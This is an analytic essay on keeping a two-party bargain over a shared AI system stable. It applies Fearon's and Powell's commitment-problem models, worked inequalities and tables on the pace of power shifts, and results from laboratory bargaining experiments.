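# Pacing and smoothing capability gains to keep bargains over a shared AI stable

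## A shared AI, the bargain behind it, and why a coming power shift can break it

A shared AI is a single AI system whose objective or use several parties set by agreement. Suppose two states (or companies), A and B, fund one together. They agree that its objective will weight A's interests at 80 and B's at 20, because A has more chips, researchers and money when they sign. Both also expect B to become the stronger party within a few years. A can foresee that B will then demand a better split, so A may break the agreement now, while it is still stronger. Pacing and smoothing address this problem by keeping each change in the parties' relative strength small enough, or slow enough, that neither gains by leaving first.

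No parties have yet struck such a bargain over an advanced AI. A and B are an illustration, and most of the theory behind the remedies comes from political scientists who study war. There is also a small literature on jointly owned AI. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) describes two nations or companies deciding whether to build one AI to serve them both. If they cannot agree on how it should behave, they build separate, competing AIs instead. Between states, that could lead to an arms race that leaves each side less time to make its system safe.

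### What the bargain fixes

The parties whom a shared AI serves are its principals, and the first thing they have to settle is what the AI should aim at. The usual starting point is a weighted sum. Each principal's utility is a number for how good an outcome is for that principal, and the AI picks the action with the highest total:

U = 0.8 × U(A) + 0.2 × U(B)

These weights set the rate at which the AI trades one party's benefit against another's, not the share each party receives. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) uses the example of a robot that divides a cake between two owners, A and B, where half a cake is worth 20 to either owner and a whole cake 30. Under 80-to-20 weights, one unit of benefit to A counts for as much as four units to B. Giving A the whole cake scores 24, splitting it scores 20, and giving it all to B scores 6, so the robot gives A the whole cake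 every time.

Critch and Russell also show that fixed weights serve the principals badly when they hold different beliefs. Suppose one principal is 90 percent sure the cake will be red and the other is 90 percent sure it will be green. If the robot gives the whole cake to whoever guessed right, each expects a utility of 27, against 20 from an even split. Both therefore prefer an AI whose weights shift with the evidence. So a change of weights doesn't by itself show that a bargain is failing, provided the principals agreed to the rule beforehand. But this model assumes that the principals choose a policy once and the machine then carries it out. It leaves out the possibility that one of them walks away partway through, which is where the trouble between A and B starts.

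A working agreement has to cover a good deal more than the objective. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is a tentative design for a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do nearly all the economically useful work people do). It is unusually concrete about who would hold what:

- The United States gets 52 percent of the votes, enough to carry ordinary decisions alone.
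- Major decisions, which include the AI's basic aims, its deployment and any release of the model, need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members.
- Half of the data centres stand in the United States and the rest in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding member can reach a kill switch.
- Each founding member holds a part of the encrypted model, and nobody can decrypt it unless two thirds of them agree.

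The kill switches and the divided model are meant to guard against the United States seizing the data centres once the AGI exists. Custody matters because it determines what a principal could do on its own.

A principal can break the bargain in several ways. It can leave with a copy of the model, if custody arrangements allow, restart its own programme, sabotage the shared system or use force. Forethought mentions cyber attacks, strikes on data centres, war and a rival programme among the threats that other countries might make against an American project that shut them out. A principal's lock-in payoff is what it can secure for good by breaking the bargain now, minus what it loses by doing so. No principal will knowingly accept less than that from the bargain.

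### The commitment problem

Each of these exits wastes something, so there is always a deal that both sides would prefer. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, makes this argument for two actors dividing a territory, and it also applies to A and B. Suppose the shared AI yields 100 units of benefit a year and, for simplicity, that the agreed terms divide them 80 to 20. A break would lead to a contest for all 100 units, which A would win with probability 0.8. Each side would lose 10 units a year in the contest, whether or not it won. A can therefore expect 70 units a year from a break, and B can expect 10. Both sides would do better under any division that gives A between 70 and 90 units, and the agreed terms are in the middle of that range.

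If A's chance of winning falls to 0.4 next year and stays there, a break next year would be worth 30 to A and 50 to B, so the acceptable divisions would leave A with between 30 and 50. The old terms give B only 20. B can promise today to honour them, and may mean it, but next year B will have no reason to settle for 20 when a contest would bring it 50. This is the commitment problem, in which the rising party cannot bind itself today to keep the old terms once it is stronger.

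B could try to compensate A in advance. It can hand over at most all 100 units this year, and from next year on it will leave A at most 50. Over two years, A collects up to 150 by staying and 140 by breaking. Over three years, it collects up to 200 by staying and 210 by breaking, and every further year adds 20 to the advantage of breaking. If A cares enough about the long run, it breaks at once, even though both sides would have done better under the old terms forever. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) generalizes this into a condition that compares the shift in power in one period with what the parties save by not fighting.

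The argument does not depend on malice or misunderstanding. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), stresses that the two sides may know each other's strength and motives perfectly. In his account, the declining party attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, not because it fears a later attack. His example is 1914, when German leaders watched Russian military power grow. A stronger Russia could have pushed harder in the Balkans without attacking Germany or Austria, and a promise not to do so would have been so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing.

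Powell finds the same structure in coups, long civil wars and legislatures that constrain their successors. The parties divide a stream of benefits but cannot commit to future divisions. Each can use some form of power to lock in a share, but doing so destroys part of the stream, and the amount each could lock in changes over time. If the parties could commit, the problem would go away. Powell compares this with two firms in a contract dispute, which will choose arbitration over a costly lawsuit, but only if the arbitration is binding. Two companies under one legal system are therefore better placed to share an AI than two states, as long as a court could still enforce the contract after one of them had taken the model.

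Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, think this difficulty could be especially acute with AI. They consider a United States that gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it can prevail in every form of power and keep that position indefinitely. Penalties that look large today, such as a damaged reputation or forfeited money, might look trivial to a country in that position, so a promise backed by them would reassure nobody. People disagree about whether AI can confer such an advantage. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* puts the chance above 50 percent for a country that develops superintelligence alone. Fearon is doubtful, arguing in his chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that a state able to destroy some of an attacker's cities stays dangerous to invade, whatever AI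 the attacker has.

If Fearon's doubt is right, the power shift would be smaller, but rivals could still fear one, and Patell and Guest point out that rivals may act on a threat they merely perceive. War is also not the most likely way for the bargain to break. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives reasons to doubt a preventive war, including the difficulty of eliminating a rival's programme, although nuclear-armed states might still run grave risks, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, to stop a rival gaining a decisive lead. A and B could more easily leave the bargain by copying the model or starting a rival programme, and these exits deserve at least as much attention as war. The bargaining theory of war also assumes that leaders calculate. Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, call the theory well established and name the rationality of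 decision-makers as its major challenge.

### Capability, gap and authority

Proposals to "slow AI down" tend to conflate three quantities: how capable the AI is, the gap between what each principal could get without the bargain, and how much authority each holds over the shared system. A and B are in trouble because the gap is about to change while their authority stays as they set it.

Slowing capability gains does not necessarily slow changes in the gap in power between the parties. If A and B stop improving their shared AI, B can still improve its prospects outside the bargain by building power stations, buying chips and training engineers. Shares of computing power roughly measure such a gap. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) puts them at about 75 percent for the United States, 15 percent for China and 5 percent for the European Union. If all three doubled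 their stock of chips, they could train far more capable systems, but their shares would not change. If they all stopped training and one kept building data centres, its share would grow even though capability stayed the same.

Capability gains and power shifts do often happen together. Patell and Guest note that a small lead in AI may compound into a much larger one, in which case slowing AI progress also slows the growth of the gap. A more capable shared AI is also worth more to anyone who seizes it. But authority can shift independently of capability. Under Forethought's plan, outsiders buy 23 percent of the equity in stages, and countries among them gain votes as they buy, so votes would shift on the schedule of share sales, however capable the AI was by then.

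### Smaller, slower, or in more steps

Fearon notes that a rising state may avoid an attack by limiting the sources of its new strength or transferring some of them to the other side. He interprets the old diplomatic custom of "compensation", in which a power that gained territory was expected to let the others gain some too, as an example of this. B, the rising party, therefore has its own reason to accept limits on its growing power.

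There are four main remedies. Staged release gives one group after another access to a finished capability, with a check before each expansion. Shared rules on pace delay when AI reaches a given capability. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to help build the tools for such a slowdown. Incremental handover moves votes or control from one principal to another in tranches. Phased obligations, which arms-control treaties use, set the order in which the sides carry out their duties, so that neither has to do everything before the other has done anything.

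These remedies can change a power shift in different ways, and the choice matters. One way is to make the shift smaller. Suppose A's chance of winning a contest falls to 0.65 rather than 0.4. A break would then be worth 25 to B, so B can credibly promise A up to 75 a year, more than the 70 A could lock in today. A then has no reason to break, however suddenly the change comes. A smaller shift is the most reliable remedy but probably the hardest to obtain, since B has to give up some of its future strength permanently.

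If A's chance falls to 0.4 over twenty years instead of one, A ends up just as weak, but it can enjoy good terms for much of that time, and B has many years in which to compensate it for staying. How much this helps depends on how A values the distant future. If A cared about benefits thirty years away exactly as much as next year's, the delay would matter little to it.

A shift can be divided into more steps without becoming slower or smaller. A step is the part of a shift that happens before the parties can next respond or renegotiate. Suppose A's chance still falls to 0.4 within the same year, but in four quarterly steps of 0.1. A can now check each quarter whether B is keeping to the terms, and B can gain less before A can respond. But A still faces at most 50 units a year from next year on, so the calculation that led it to break the bargain gives the same result. Finer steps help against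 surprise and cheating, but they do little to keep a patient party from breaking the bargain if it can foresee the full shift, unless they also make that shift slower or smaller.

Sarah Kreps, in another chapter of the Perry World House collection, argues that a fast, visible advance toward AGI could be safer than a long, obscure one. She holds that the most dangerous time is the interval before AGI arrives, when states cannot tell what their rivals can do. Her argument assumes that governments can follow progress through published evaluations, computing footprints and similar signs. It also concerns conflict caused by uncertainty about the other side, whereas A and B come into conflict despite knowing everything. Still, her concern is relevant to designing a slowdown, because one that drives work into secret may ease the commitment problem but leave both parties guessing how far the shift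 has already gone.

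## How large and how fast a shift a bargain can bear

A stays in the bargain only if staying offers it at least as much as breaking. Political scientists have expressed this condition as an inequality, which gives rough figures, given a few assumed values, for how small or how slow a power shift has to be for the bargain to hold. The values for A and B are only illustrative, since nobody has been able to measure what a party would gain by breaking a bargain over a shared AI.

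### The most that staying can offer

Suppose the shared AI yields a benefit of 1 each period, which A and B divide. A period is the time between chances to renegotiate, and a year is a convenient choice. The discount factor, d, is the value today of a benefit of 1 next period, and it lies between 0 and 1. At d = 0.95, a benefit of 1 every year forever is worth 1/(1 − d), or 20, today. Multiplying such totals by 1 − d turns them into averages per period, which are easier to compare.

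If A, the declining party, breaks the bargain in period t, it locks in a share p(t) of all later benefits but loses c per period, so breaking is worth p(t) − c. The share can represent A's chance of winning everything, as in a war, or the portion A could take by leaving with a copy of the model.

The value of staying depends on the terms, but it has a ceiling:

1. For the next k periods, A can receive at most the whole benefit. These periods have a weight of 1 − d^k in the average.
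2. In period t+k, B could break the bargain itself. It would lock in 1 − p(t+k), less its own cost c', and from then on it will accept nothing less.
3. A can therefore expect at most p(t+k) + c' in the later periods, which have the remaining weight, d^k.

The bargain cannot last if, for any number of periods k,

p(t) − c > (1 − d^k) + d^k × (p(t+k) + c')

The right-hand side is a weighted average of 1, which A gets in its good years, and the most A can get afterwards. So if the whole shift is no larger than the sum of the two costs, the inequality never holds, however sudden the shift is. If the shift is larger, its speed and the parties' patience both matter. The closer d is to 1, the less the good years count.

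Patience usually makes cooperation easier. In *The Inefficient Use of Power*, Powell (2004) points out that sufficiently patient players can always sustain an efficient agreement when the same game repeats without change. His condition for breakdown never holds in such a game because nobody's power shifts. When power shifts, however, a patient party that is losing power gives more weight to the long period in which it will be weak.

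### Powell's condition for a large, rapid shift

With k = 1, the inequality is the one Powell derives for a declining and a rising state that bargain over territory. He writes δ for the discount factor, p_t for the rising state's chance of winning a war, Δ for the amount by which that chance grows each period, and d and r for the declining and rising states' costs. The declining state prefers to fight if

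δΔ > (1 − δ)p_t + d + δr

Replacing p_t with 1 − p(t) and renaming the other terms gives the inequality for A and B. If the parties are very patient, the inequality reduces to Δ > d + r, so one period's shift only has to exceed the combined losses from fighting.

In his 2006 article, Powell calls the general version the inefficiency condition. The bargain fails if B's lock-in payoff, after discounting, grows in a single period by more than the bargaining surplus, which is the total benefit minus what each party could lock in alone.

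In the 2006 article, fighting destroys a fraction f of the benefits instead of imposing a separate loss on each side, and patient parties are sure to fight once Δ(1 − f) > f. If f is 0.1, the threshold for Δ is about 0.11, compared with 0.10 when each side separately loses 0.05. The difference is too small to matter for A and B.

Powell also uses the condition to explain wars that start because attacking first is an advantage. A state that holds back gives its rival the chance to attack first, which is itself a shift in power. If fighting destroys a tenth of the benefits, patient parties are sure to fight once a side's chance of winning is more than about 0.11 higher when it strikes first than when it is struck first. A shared AI could have the same weakness if whichever party copied the model first could then shut the other out. The bargain could fail even though the parties' underlying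 strength never changed. Slowing AI development would not help, but better custody of the model might.

### Why small steps can still fail

Suppose A's share falls from 0.8 to 0.2, each side's cost is 0.05 (half the cost assumed earlier), and d is 0.95. A then gets 0.75 by breaking at the outset. The table compares this with the most A could get by staying over different numbers of periods.

| Path of A's share | Periods compared (k) | Breaking now | Most that staying offers | Result |
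|---|---|---|---|---|
| One jump | 1 | 0.75 | 0.29 | Fails |
| Six steps of 0.1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.76 | Passes |
| Six steps of 0.1 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.68 | Fails |
| Six steps of 0.1 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.45 | Fails |
| 22 equal steps | 22 | 0.75 | 0.76 | Passes |
| 22 equal steps | 14 | 0.75 | 0.74 | Fails |
| 24 equal steps | 14 | 0.75 | 0.76 | Passes |

The single jump fails by a wide margin. Six steps of 0.1 also fail, even though they look safe from one period to the next and Powell's condition does not rule them out (in his notation, the left-hand side is 0.095 and the right-hand side is 0.1075). A can see further than one period ahead, and even if B gave it everything for two periods, A would do better by breaking the bargain now. Over six periods, the comparison favors breaking by much more.

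*Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (Krainin 2017) makes the general point that slow but persistent shifts in power can cause war, even when no single step is large enough to do so. Powell's model allows power to shift over many periods, but his condition for war compares only neighbouring periods, so it can miss a long decline made up of small steps.

The end-point test compares A's position today with its position when the shift is complete. The shift passes this test once d^k falls to a third, which takes about 22 periods. A shift in equal steps takes slightly longer, because after 14 periods B would already be strong enough to reject terms that still gave A everything. A shift spread over 24 periods passes every comparison. If a period is a year, A and B need more than two decades for a change they might have hoped to make in six annual steps.

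Cutting the shift into more pieces doesn't shorten the required time, which depends heavily on the assumptions. With a discount factor of 0.9, the shift needs 11 periods to pass the end-point test, and with 0.99 it needs 110. A smaller shift needs less time. The earlier example, in which A's chance of winning fell to 0.4 and each side's cost was 0.1, needs 10 years to pass, so spreading that shift over 20 leaves a good margin.

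A higher cost of breaking the bargain allows larger single steps but does much less to shorten the whole process. With a cost of 0.05 for each side, the first step can be as large as 0.11 before the one-period test fails. If the cost were only 0.01 for each side, perhaps because copying the model is easy, the limit would drop to about 0.03, and the end-point test would require 26 periods instead of 22.

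B could also pay A from some other source. The ceiling assumes that B can offer no more than the current period's benefit, which is why Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, finds that fighting is more likely when that benefit happens to be small. He suggests that borrowing or foreign aid could ease the problem. In the six-step example, B would have to pay A about six years' worth of the AI's entire benefit at the start and also give up the whole benefit for six years. For the single jump, B would have to pay more than nine years' worth. A rich state might manage this while the AI's benefits are small compared with its economy, but probably not once the AI produces much of its income.

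If the test fails, A may still delay breaking the bargain, because it sometimes gains by collecting another year's benefit first. With these numbers, that is possible if A's share will fall by less than about 0.013 in the coming year. A shift that starts very slowly and speeds up later can therefore produce years of peace followed by a break, even when both parties foresaw the whole path. Krainin's work also covers such delayed wars. A few quiet years at the start are thus weak evidence that a pacing agreement has solved the problem.

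### What growing stakes do

We have assumed so far that the benefit stays the same size, but an improving AI would presumably yield more each year. If the benefit grows by a factor of g each period, and the losses from breaking the bargain grow with it, the benefit k periods ahead is g^k times as large and A discounts it by d^k. The inequality keeps its form, with d × g in place of d.

Even modest growth makes a large difference:

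| Growth in the benefit per period | d × g | Periods needed to pass the end-point test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 22 |
| 2 percent | 0.969 | 35 |
| 4 percent | 0.988 | about 91 |

At about 5.3 percent, d × g reaches 1 and no delay is long enough. A gets good terms early, while the benefit is still small, and the large benefits arrive once B is strong. Even if B gives A everything for two decades, that does not make up for A's poor terms afterwards.

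This gives A and B a reason to slow overall capability growth even if doing so doesn't change the path of their relative strength. Suppose A's share will fall from 0.8 to 0.2 over 40 years whether or not they slow growth. The bargain fails the end-point test with 4 percent growth in the benefit, but passes if they agree to hold growth to 2 percent. They could get a similar result by leaving growth alone and spreading the shift over more than 90 years, but few governments could plan that far ahead.

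Growth harms the bargain when it comes during or after the shift in relative strength, because it increases how much is at stake in the years when A is weak. A burst of growth that ends before the shift begins does not have this effect, since A gets the larger benefit while it is still strong. Parties that expect a burst might therefore do better to delay the shift until the burst ends than to suppress the burst.

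How large a shift a bargain can bear also depends on whether the penalty for breaking it grows as fast as the benefit. If the penalty is a fixed sum, such as a forfeited deposit, it shrinks as a share of what is at stake, and smaller shifts become enough to break the bargain. Patell and Guest suggest that a deposit could grow with the depositor's economy, or consist of things that powerful AI would not make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts.

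Some forecasts of AI's effects include growth far above 4 percent a year. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2023 survey in which more than half of the AI experts gave at least even odds that technology would be advancing more than ten times as fast within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Sceptics reply that new ideas still have to pass through procurement and production. If the experts are right, and the extra technology turns into benefits at a similar rate, A and B could not rely on a slow shift alone. They would also have to limit growth, make the shift smaller or find a way to bind B.

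### What a passed test leaves open

Passing these tests removes one reason for the bargain to fail, but the bargain may still not hold. The ceiling assumes that B gives A the entire benefit until the shift is complete, which B may be unwilling or unable to do. If A receives at most 0.9 of the benefit in the meantime, the shift must take 29 periods instead of 22 to pass the end-point test. If A keeps only its original 0.8, the shift must take 47. An agreement that fixes the parties' shares for its whole term therefore needs a much slower shift than one that lets B give A a larger share early on.

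Bargains also fail for reasons unrelated to shifts in power between the parties. In his 2006 article, Powell considers a state in which two factions compete for control. The faction in power may choose war over a better settlement if winning would help it stay in office, because it prefers a large share of a smaller total to a small share of a larger one. A government or a company's board might leave a shared AI for the same reason, even if the pacing agreement met every test above.

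A slow shift is also risky because it leaves A strong for longer. On the 24-year schedule, A could still lock in at least half the benefits, after costs, at any point in the first ten years. Suppose the bargain also has a 2 percent chance each year of breaking for some other reason, such as a misread crisis or a reckless new leader. The chance of at least one such break is 36 percent over 22 years and 84 percent over 91 years. Pacing is worthwhile only if it removes more danger than the extra years add. If this background risk is high, a smaller shift is much better than a slower one.

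It is uncertain how often shifts in power are large enough to cause real conflicts. Powell notes that his earlier work found the shifts produced by uneven economic growth too small to explain wars through this mechanism, although he admits that plausible values are hard to estimate. In his later chapter, he adds that states can offset a shock by spending more on arms. Both objections apply most strongly to the one-period condition. Uneven growth may shift power very little in a year but a great deal over thirty, and Krainin's result makes the small steps relevant again over that longer period. A could still rearm, so its decline may be smaller than forecast.

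The best statistical evidence comes from American state politics. Powell cites work by de Figueiredo on the line-item veto, which lets a governor strike out parts of a spending bill. The theory predicts that a party that usually holds the governorship but controls the legislature only briefly will grant this power while it can, and de Figueiredo's findings support this. De Figueiredo and Vanden Bergh also found that Democrats were more likely to impose binding procedures on state agencies when they expected to lose control soon.

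Powell warns that these findings may not carry over to places with weak institutions. In a legislature, a few seats can turn a minority into a majority, and the rules determine exactly what the majority gains. The balance of power between two states has no such clear thresholds or rules. The closest evidence on armed conflict that he cites is a study by Fearon and Laitin of 30 civil wars, chosen at random from 139 that had begun since 1945. Changes in foreign support for one side tended to coincide with the end of a war, and most of them did not seem to result from events in the war. This is consistent with the idea that sudden shifts in power matter, but it concerns how wars end rather than why they start. Laboratory experiments provide a cleaner test because researchers can set the size of a shift directly.

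### When capability arrives in one jump

Spreading a shift over 24 years requires someone to control its pace, but some of the advantages that worry governments might arrive all at once. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems so quickly that one state gains a decisive lead before others can react. A state might also suddenly gain a system that can find an opponent's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or a missile defence that stops every missile.

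In the inequality, a decisive jump reduces A's later share almost to zero and removes most of what B would lose by breaking, since B could then prevail at little risk. One period before such a jump, A would get at most 0.05 by staying and 0.75 by breaking. If A can see the jump coming, no division of that last year's benefit will keep it in the bargain. Even if the jump is announced early, A would still break the bargain shortly before it happens, although A and B might first cooperate for decades because both gain by putting off a damaging break.

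Uncertainty about when a shift will come can help a bargain survive it. Consider the earlier case in which A's share drops from 0.8 to 0.2, but with the drop coming without warning and with the same probability each year until it happens. If only the next year mattered, the bargain could survive an annual probability of up to about 19 percent. When later years count too, it passes every comparison at 5 percent but not at 6 percent. At 5 percent the drop is on average 20 years away, so A can expect many good years first, much as it could with a slow shift. But this holds only while nobody can tell that the drop is close. If a forecast showed that it would happen next year, A would again face a known jump.

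For a similar reason, Patell and Guest think the United States could reassure its rivals. A rival may doubt that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, that the United States is about to gain one, or that it would use one to threaten the rival's survival. Each doubt lowers the loss the rival expects from waiting, so a promise might be enough to reassure it even if the same promise would fail with a rival that was sure the jump was coming.

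If the jump is certain, they find most promises inadequate, because penalties that deter a state today may do little to deter it afterwards. They call this the power-shift problem. In their model, a state that would like to dominate its rivals keeps its word only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the gain from domination. Spending money in advance to show good intentions doesn't help, because an aggressive state would spend the same amount to avoid being attacked before it was ready.

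The penalty they consider most promising is a deposit that the rising state forfeits if it breaks its word. For instance, the state could keep a large stock of AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. Or it could get its deposit back a fixed number of years after its AI reaches an agreed capability. This would act as a kind of pacing, because it would delay the state's freedom to exploit the capability and give a rival those years to negotiate or catch up. However, a state with a decisive advantage might seize the deposit, although its holder could threaten to destroy it first.

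The terms of a bargain can also cause a jump in power. In his 2006 article, Powell discusses a model by Fearon in which two states bargain over territory that itself gives military strength. If each small concession shifts power only slightly, they never fight, even though the declining state gives up more and more. But a concession that includes something like a mountain pass can suddenly change who would win, and in Fearon's version such a jump can lead to war whatever its size. Powell shows that this result depends on very patient states losing almost nothing by fighting. If fighting always destroys a fraction f of the benefits, a jump has to be at least f/(1 − f) to make war certain, or about 0.11 when fighting destroys a tenth.

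Power over a shared AI could shift suddenly even if the parties transfer control gradually. Under Forethought's plan, two thirds of the founding members together can decrypt the model. An alliance that took control of one member's part of the key after another might gain little power until it reached two thirds, when it could run the model by itself. If a schedule transferred the parts at equal intervals, nearly all the power would still move in one step. Anyone drawing up such a schedule should measure each step by what the parties could do alone after it, not by the number of parts transferred.

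An AI advantage might not be decisive, as Fearon argues, or it might not last. Some analysts cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* think espionage would make any lead short-lived. A short lead is safer for A only if B can't use it to gain a lasting advantage. A six-month lead would be enough for B to do so if B could permanently disable A's data centres. If A could rebuild them and copy B's methods, the same lead would have little effect on A's long-run prospects.

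## What laboratory experiments show about small steps

In a laboratory, researchers can set the size of a power shift, announce it to both players and count how often the declining player fights. In the experiments so far, people fight less often when fighting pays less, but the change is far more gradual than the theory predicts. None of the four power-shift experiments below compares one large shift with the same shift spread over several steps, which is the comparison most relevant to A and B. Other experiments compare gradual and sudden increases in the stakes, but the players' relative power stays the same.

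### Fighting when it pays

In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) turned the declining party's problem into a game for students at Nanjing Audit University. In each of two stages, the rising player proposes how to divide 10 tokens, and the declining player accepts or fights. A fight ends the game and cancels any earlier division. The winner takes all 20 tokens, and each side pays 5 whatever the outcome. Only the declining player can start a fight, so fear of being attacked first cannot be a reason to fight.

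In the main version, the declining player would win a fight with probability 0.8 in the first stage and 0.3 in the second. Fighting at once is worth 11 tokens on average (0.8 × 20 − 5). The rising player can offer at most 10 in the first stage. If it does, it has no reason to give anything in the second, when a fight would be worth only 1 token to its opponent. Players who care only about their average winnings should therefore always fight. In another version, the first-stage probability is 0.7, so an immediate fight is worth 9 tokens and an offer of 9 should prevent it.

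Each version had 80 players, who played 20 rounds with changing partners. Declining players fought in the first stage in 56.6 percent of games with the larger shift and 41.0 percent with the smaller one. The theory predicts 100 percent for the larger shift and zero for the smaller one.

Rising players seem to have understood their problem, since their most common first offer in both versions was all 10 tokens. They offered almost nothing in the second stage. With the larger shift, declining players accepted an offer of 10 tokens 53 percent of the time, although fighting would have earned them slightly more on average. Abbink and colleagues suggest that these players preferred a certain 10 to a gamble, or thought the offer fair because it was half of the 20 tokens. With the smaller shift, declining players still fought after a quarter of such offers, although fighting earned them a token less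 on average than accepting.

These two versions differ by only 2 tokens in what a fight is worth, so the researchers ran two more, with 40 players each. They kept the larger shift but set the cost of fighting at 9 tokens in one and 1 token in the other. The table orders all four versions by the value of an immediate fight.

| First-stage chance of winning | Cost of fighting | Value of fighting at once | Theory predicts | Fought in first stage | Fought after an offer of all 10 |
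|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 9 | 7 | Peace | 26.8% | 7.8% |
| 0.7 | 5 | 9 | Peace | 41.0% | 25.1% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 11 | Fighting | 56.6% | 46.8% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 15 | Fighting | 71.8% | 65.2% |

The theory predicts a sudden change once fighting is worth more than 10 tokens, but the rate of fighting rose steadily across the whole range. When fighting cost 9 tokens, it almost disappeared in the later rounds. If principals behave similarly, a bargain over a shared AI that only just passes the tests in the previous section would still carry a considerable risk, and it would be worth giving something up for a wider margin.

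The experiment is weaker evidence about the effect of a shift's size than it first appears. The researchers made the shift smaller by weakening the declining player at the start, and left its final chance of winning at 0.3. If they had instead let its chance of winning fall from 0.8 to 0.45, the drop would have been 35 points, which is smaller than the 40-point drop that should end in peace. The theory would still predict a fight, because fighting at once would be worth 11 tokens and staying at most 10. The important difference between the versions was the declining player's lock-in payoff. The results therefore support custody rules and penalties that make leaving less profitable at least as much as they support limits on B's growth.

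Rising players earned 6.1 tokens a round with the smaller shift and 3.7 with the larger one, but they also began the smaller shift in a stronger position. The experiments therefore don't show that a rising party gains by restraining itself.

### Promises, talk and familiar partners

If B's inability to bind itself causes the fighting, a binding promise should prevent it. Abbink and colleagues tested this with 70 players by having a computer carry out the second-stage offer that the rising player had announced in the first stage. Fighting fell from 56.6 to 44.3 percent. The fall was modest partly because rising players often promised too little. A total of 11 tokens should have been enough, but 42 percent of offers were lower. Declining players fought after 60 percent of these lower offers and 32 percent of the rest. Non-binding promises had no detectable effect on the decision to fight.

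Quek (2013), in *Rationalist Causes of War*, found a much larger effect among 70 Harvard students. Two players divided 10 points, and each lost 2 if they went to war. Before that loss, a war in the first stage would give each player 5 points, and a war in the second would give the rising player 7 and its opponent 3. When the rising player could revise its demand between the stages, 59 percent of games ended in war, compared with 20 percent when its first demand was final. Rising players who reached the second stage free to revise their demand raised it 93 percent of the time.

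Quek also swapped the two groups' rules halfway through. War rose from 22 to 67 percent of games in the group that lost enforcement and fell from 63 to 25 percent in the group that gained it. The difference between the groups is therefore unlikely to be due to one having more aggressive players.

The design of the two games may explain why binding terms helped so much more in Quek's game. There, a declining player needs only 3 of the 10 points to be as well off as in a war, so an even split is more than enough once it is final. In the Nanjing game, the declining player needs 11 of the 20 tokens, so the rising player has to settle for the smaller share. A court or treaty that enforced the terms might therefore help A and B less than binding terms helped Quek's players, because A is strong enough at the start to insist on well over half.

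In the Nanjing game, players fought less when they could chat or kept the same partner, even though neither condition made agreements binding. Two minutes of free text chat before each round cut fighting to 28.9 percent, and many pairs who chatted settled on an equal split of the 20 tokens. Playing all 20 rounds with the same partner, in the same roles, cut fighting to 37.4 percent. The theory predicts constant fighting in both cases.

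Both reductions are larger than the one that came with the smaller shift, so A and B would be unwise to replace regular talks with a pacing agreement. But the result for repeated partners probably overstates how much familiarity could help them. Those players went through the same power shift 20 times and could punish a stingy offer in the next round, whereas A and B will go through theirs once.

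### Patience, and a shift in twenty steps

In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley (2011) tested with 72 students whether patience makes a declining party harder to keep in a bargain. Each pair divided a new prize every period, and a random draw decided whether the game continued. The chance of continuing was either 0.3 or 0.7 and served as the discount factor, with a higher chance representing more patience. The declining player's chance of winning a fight fell from 0.7 to 0.3 after the first period and then stayed there. The theory predicts peace when the chance of continuing is 0.3 and a fight in the first period when it is 0.7.

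Declining players rejected 53 percent of first-period offers when the future was likely to be short and 58 percent when it was likely to be long, a gap that could be due to chance. The gap was clearer when the rising player offered at least 0.7 of the first prize, with rejection rates of 31 and 53 percent. It also widened as players gained experience. These results moderately support the theory and are discouraging for pacing, which helps patient parties least. Tingley left the effect of the shift's size to future work.

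Only one of the four experiments shifts power gradually. Jiang, Villeval and colleagues (2025), in *War and Peace*, paired 296 students at Shandong University for 21 periods each. In each pair, one player's strength rose from 0.2 to 0.8 in 20 steps of 0.03, while the other's fell by the same amount. In every period, either player could keep an equal split of a sum of money or challenge it. A challenge destroyed a tenth of the sum and divided the rest according to strength, and the challenger paid a fee of 1 percent of the original sum. When the sum stayed constant, conflict broke out in 67.8 percent of periods, compared with a predicted 76.2 percent.

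Small steps alone did not bring peace, but a declining player in this game could not secure a lasting advantage by challenging. A challenge affected only one period's money, and the pair could return to the equal split in the next. Because the peaceful terms stayed at 50–50 while strength shifted, a selfish player would gain from a challenge whenever its strength exceeded about 0.57. In theory, the stronger player challenges in the first eight periods and the last eight, and the five in between are peaceful. A and B could expect similar strain if their agreement fixed its shares permanently, however slowly their relative strength changed.

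Jiang and colleagues also varied whether the sum grew or shrank. Conflict fell to 58.4 percent of periods when the sum grew from 10,000 to 30,000 tokens, though the difference from the constant version could be chance. It reached 73.7 percent when the sum shrank from 30,000 to 10,000. The earlier conclusion that growing benefits make a bargain harder to keep depends on a party being able to seize a share of all later benefits. In this experiment an early challenge won none of the later, larger sums, so the result need not contradict that conclusion.

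The researchers attribute the pattern to reciprocity. When the sum starts small, the stronger player gives up little by keeping the peace and can hope for similar restraint once the roles reverse. Rising players did show some restraint, challenging in 75 percent of the last eight periods when the sum grew, compared with about 90 percent when it was constant.

### From students to principals

Students in the main Nanjing treatments earned about 10 dollars for an hour's play. Quek argues that such small stakes probably understate the effect of the commitment problem, since people would be more sensitive to a broken agreement if lives depended on it. That is plausible, but higher stakes could also make a fight more frightening, and in the Nanjing game a high cost of fighting did more to keep the peace than a smaller shift in power did.

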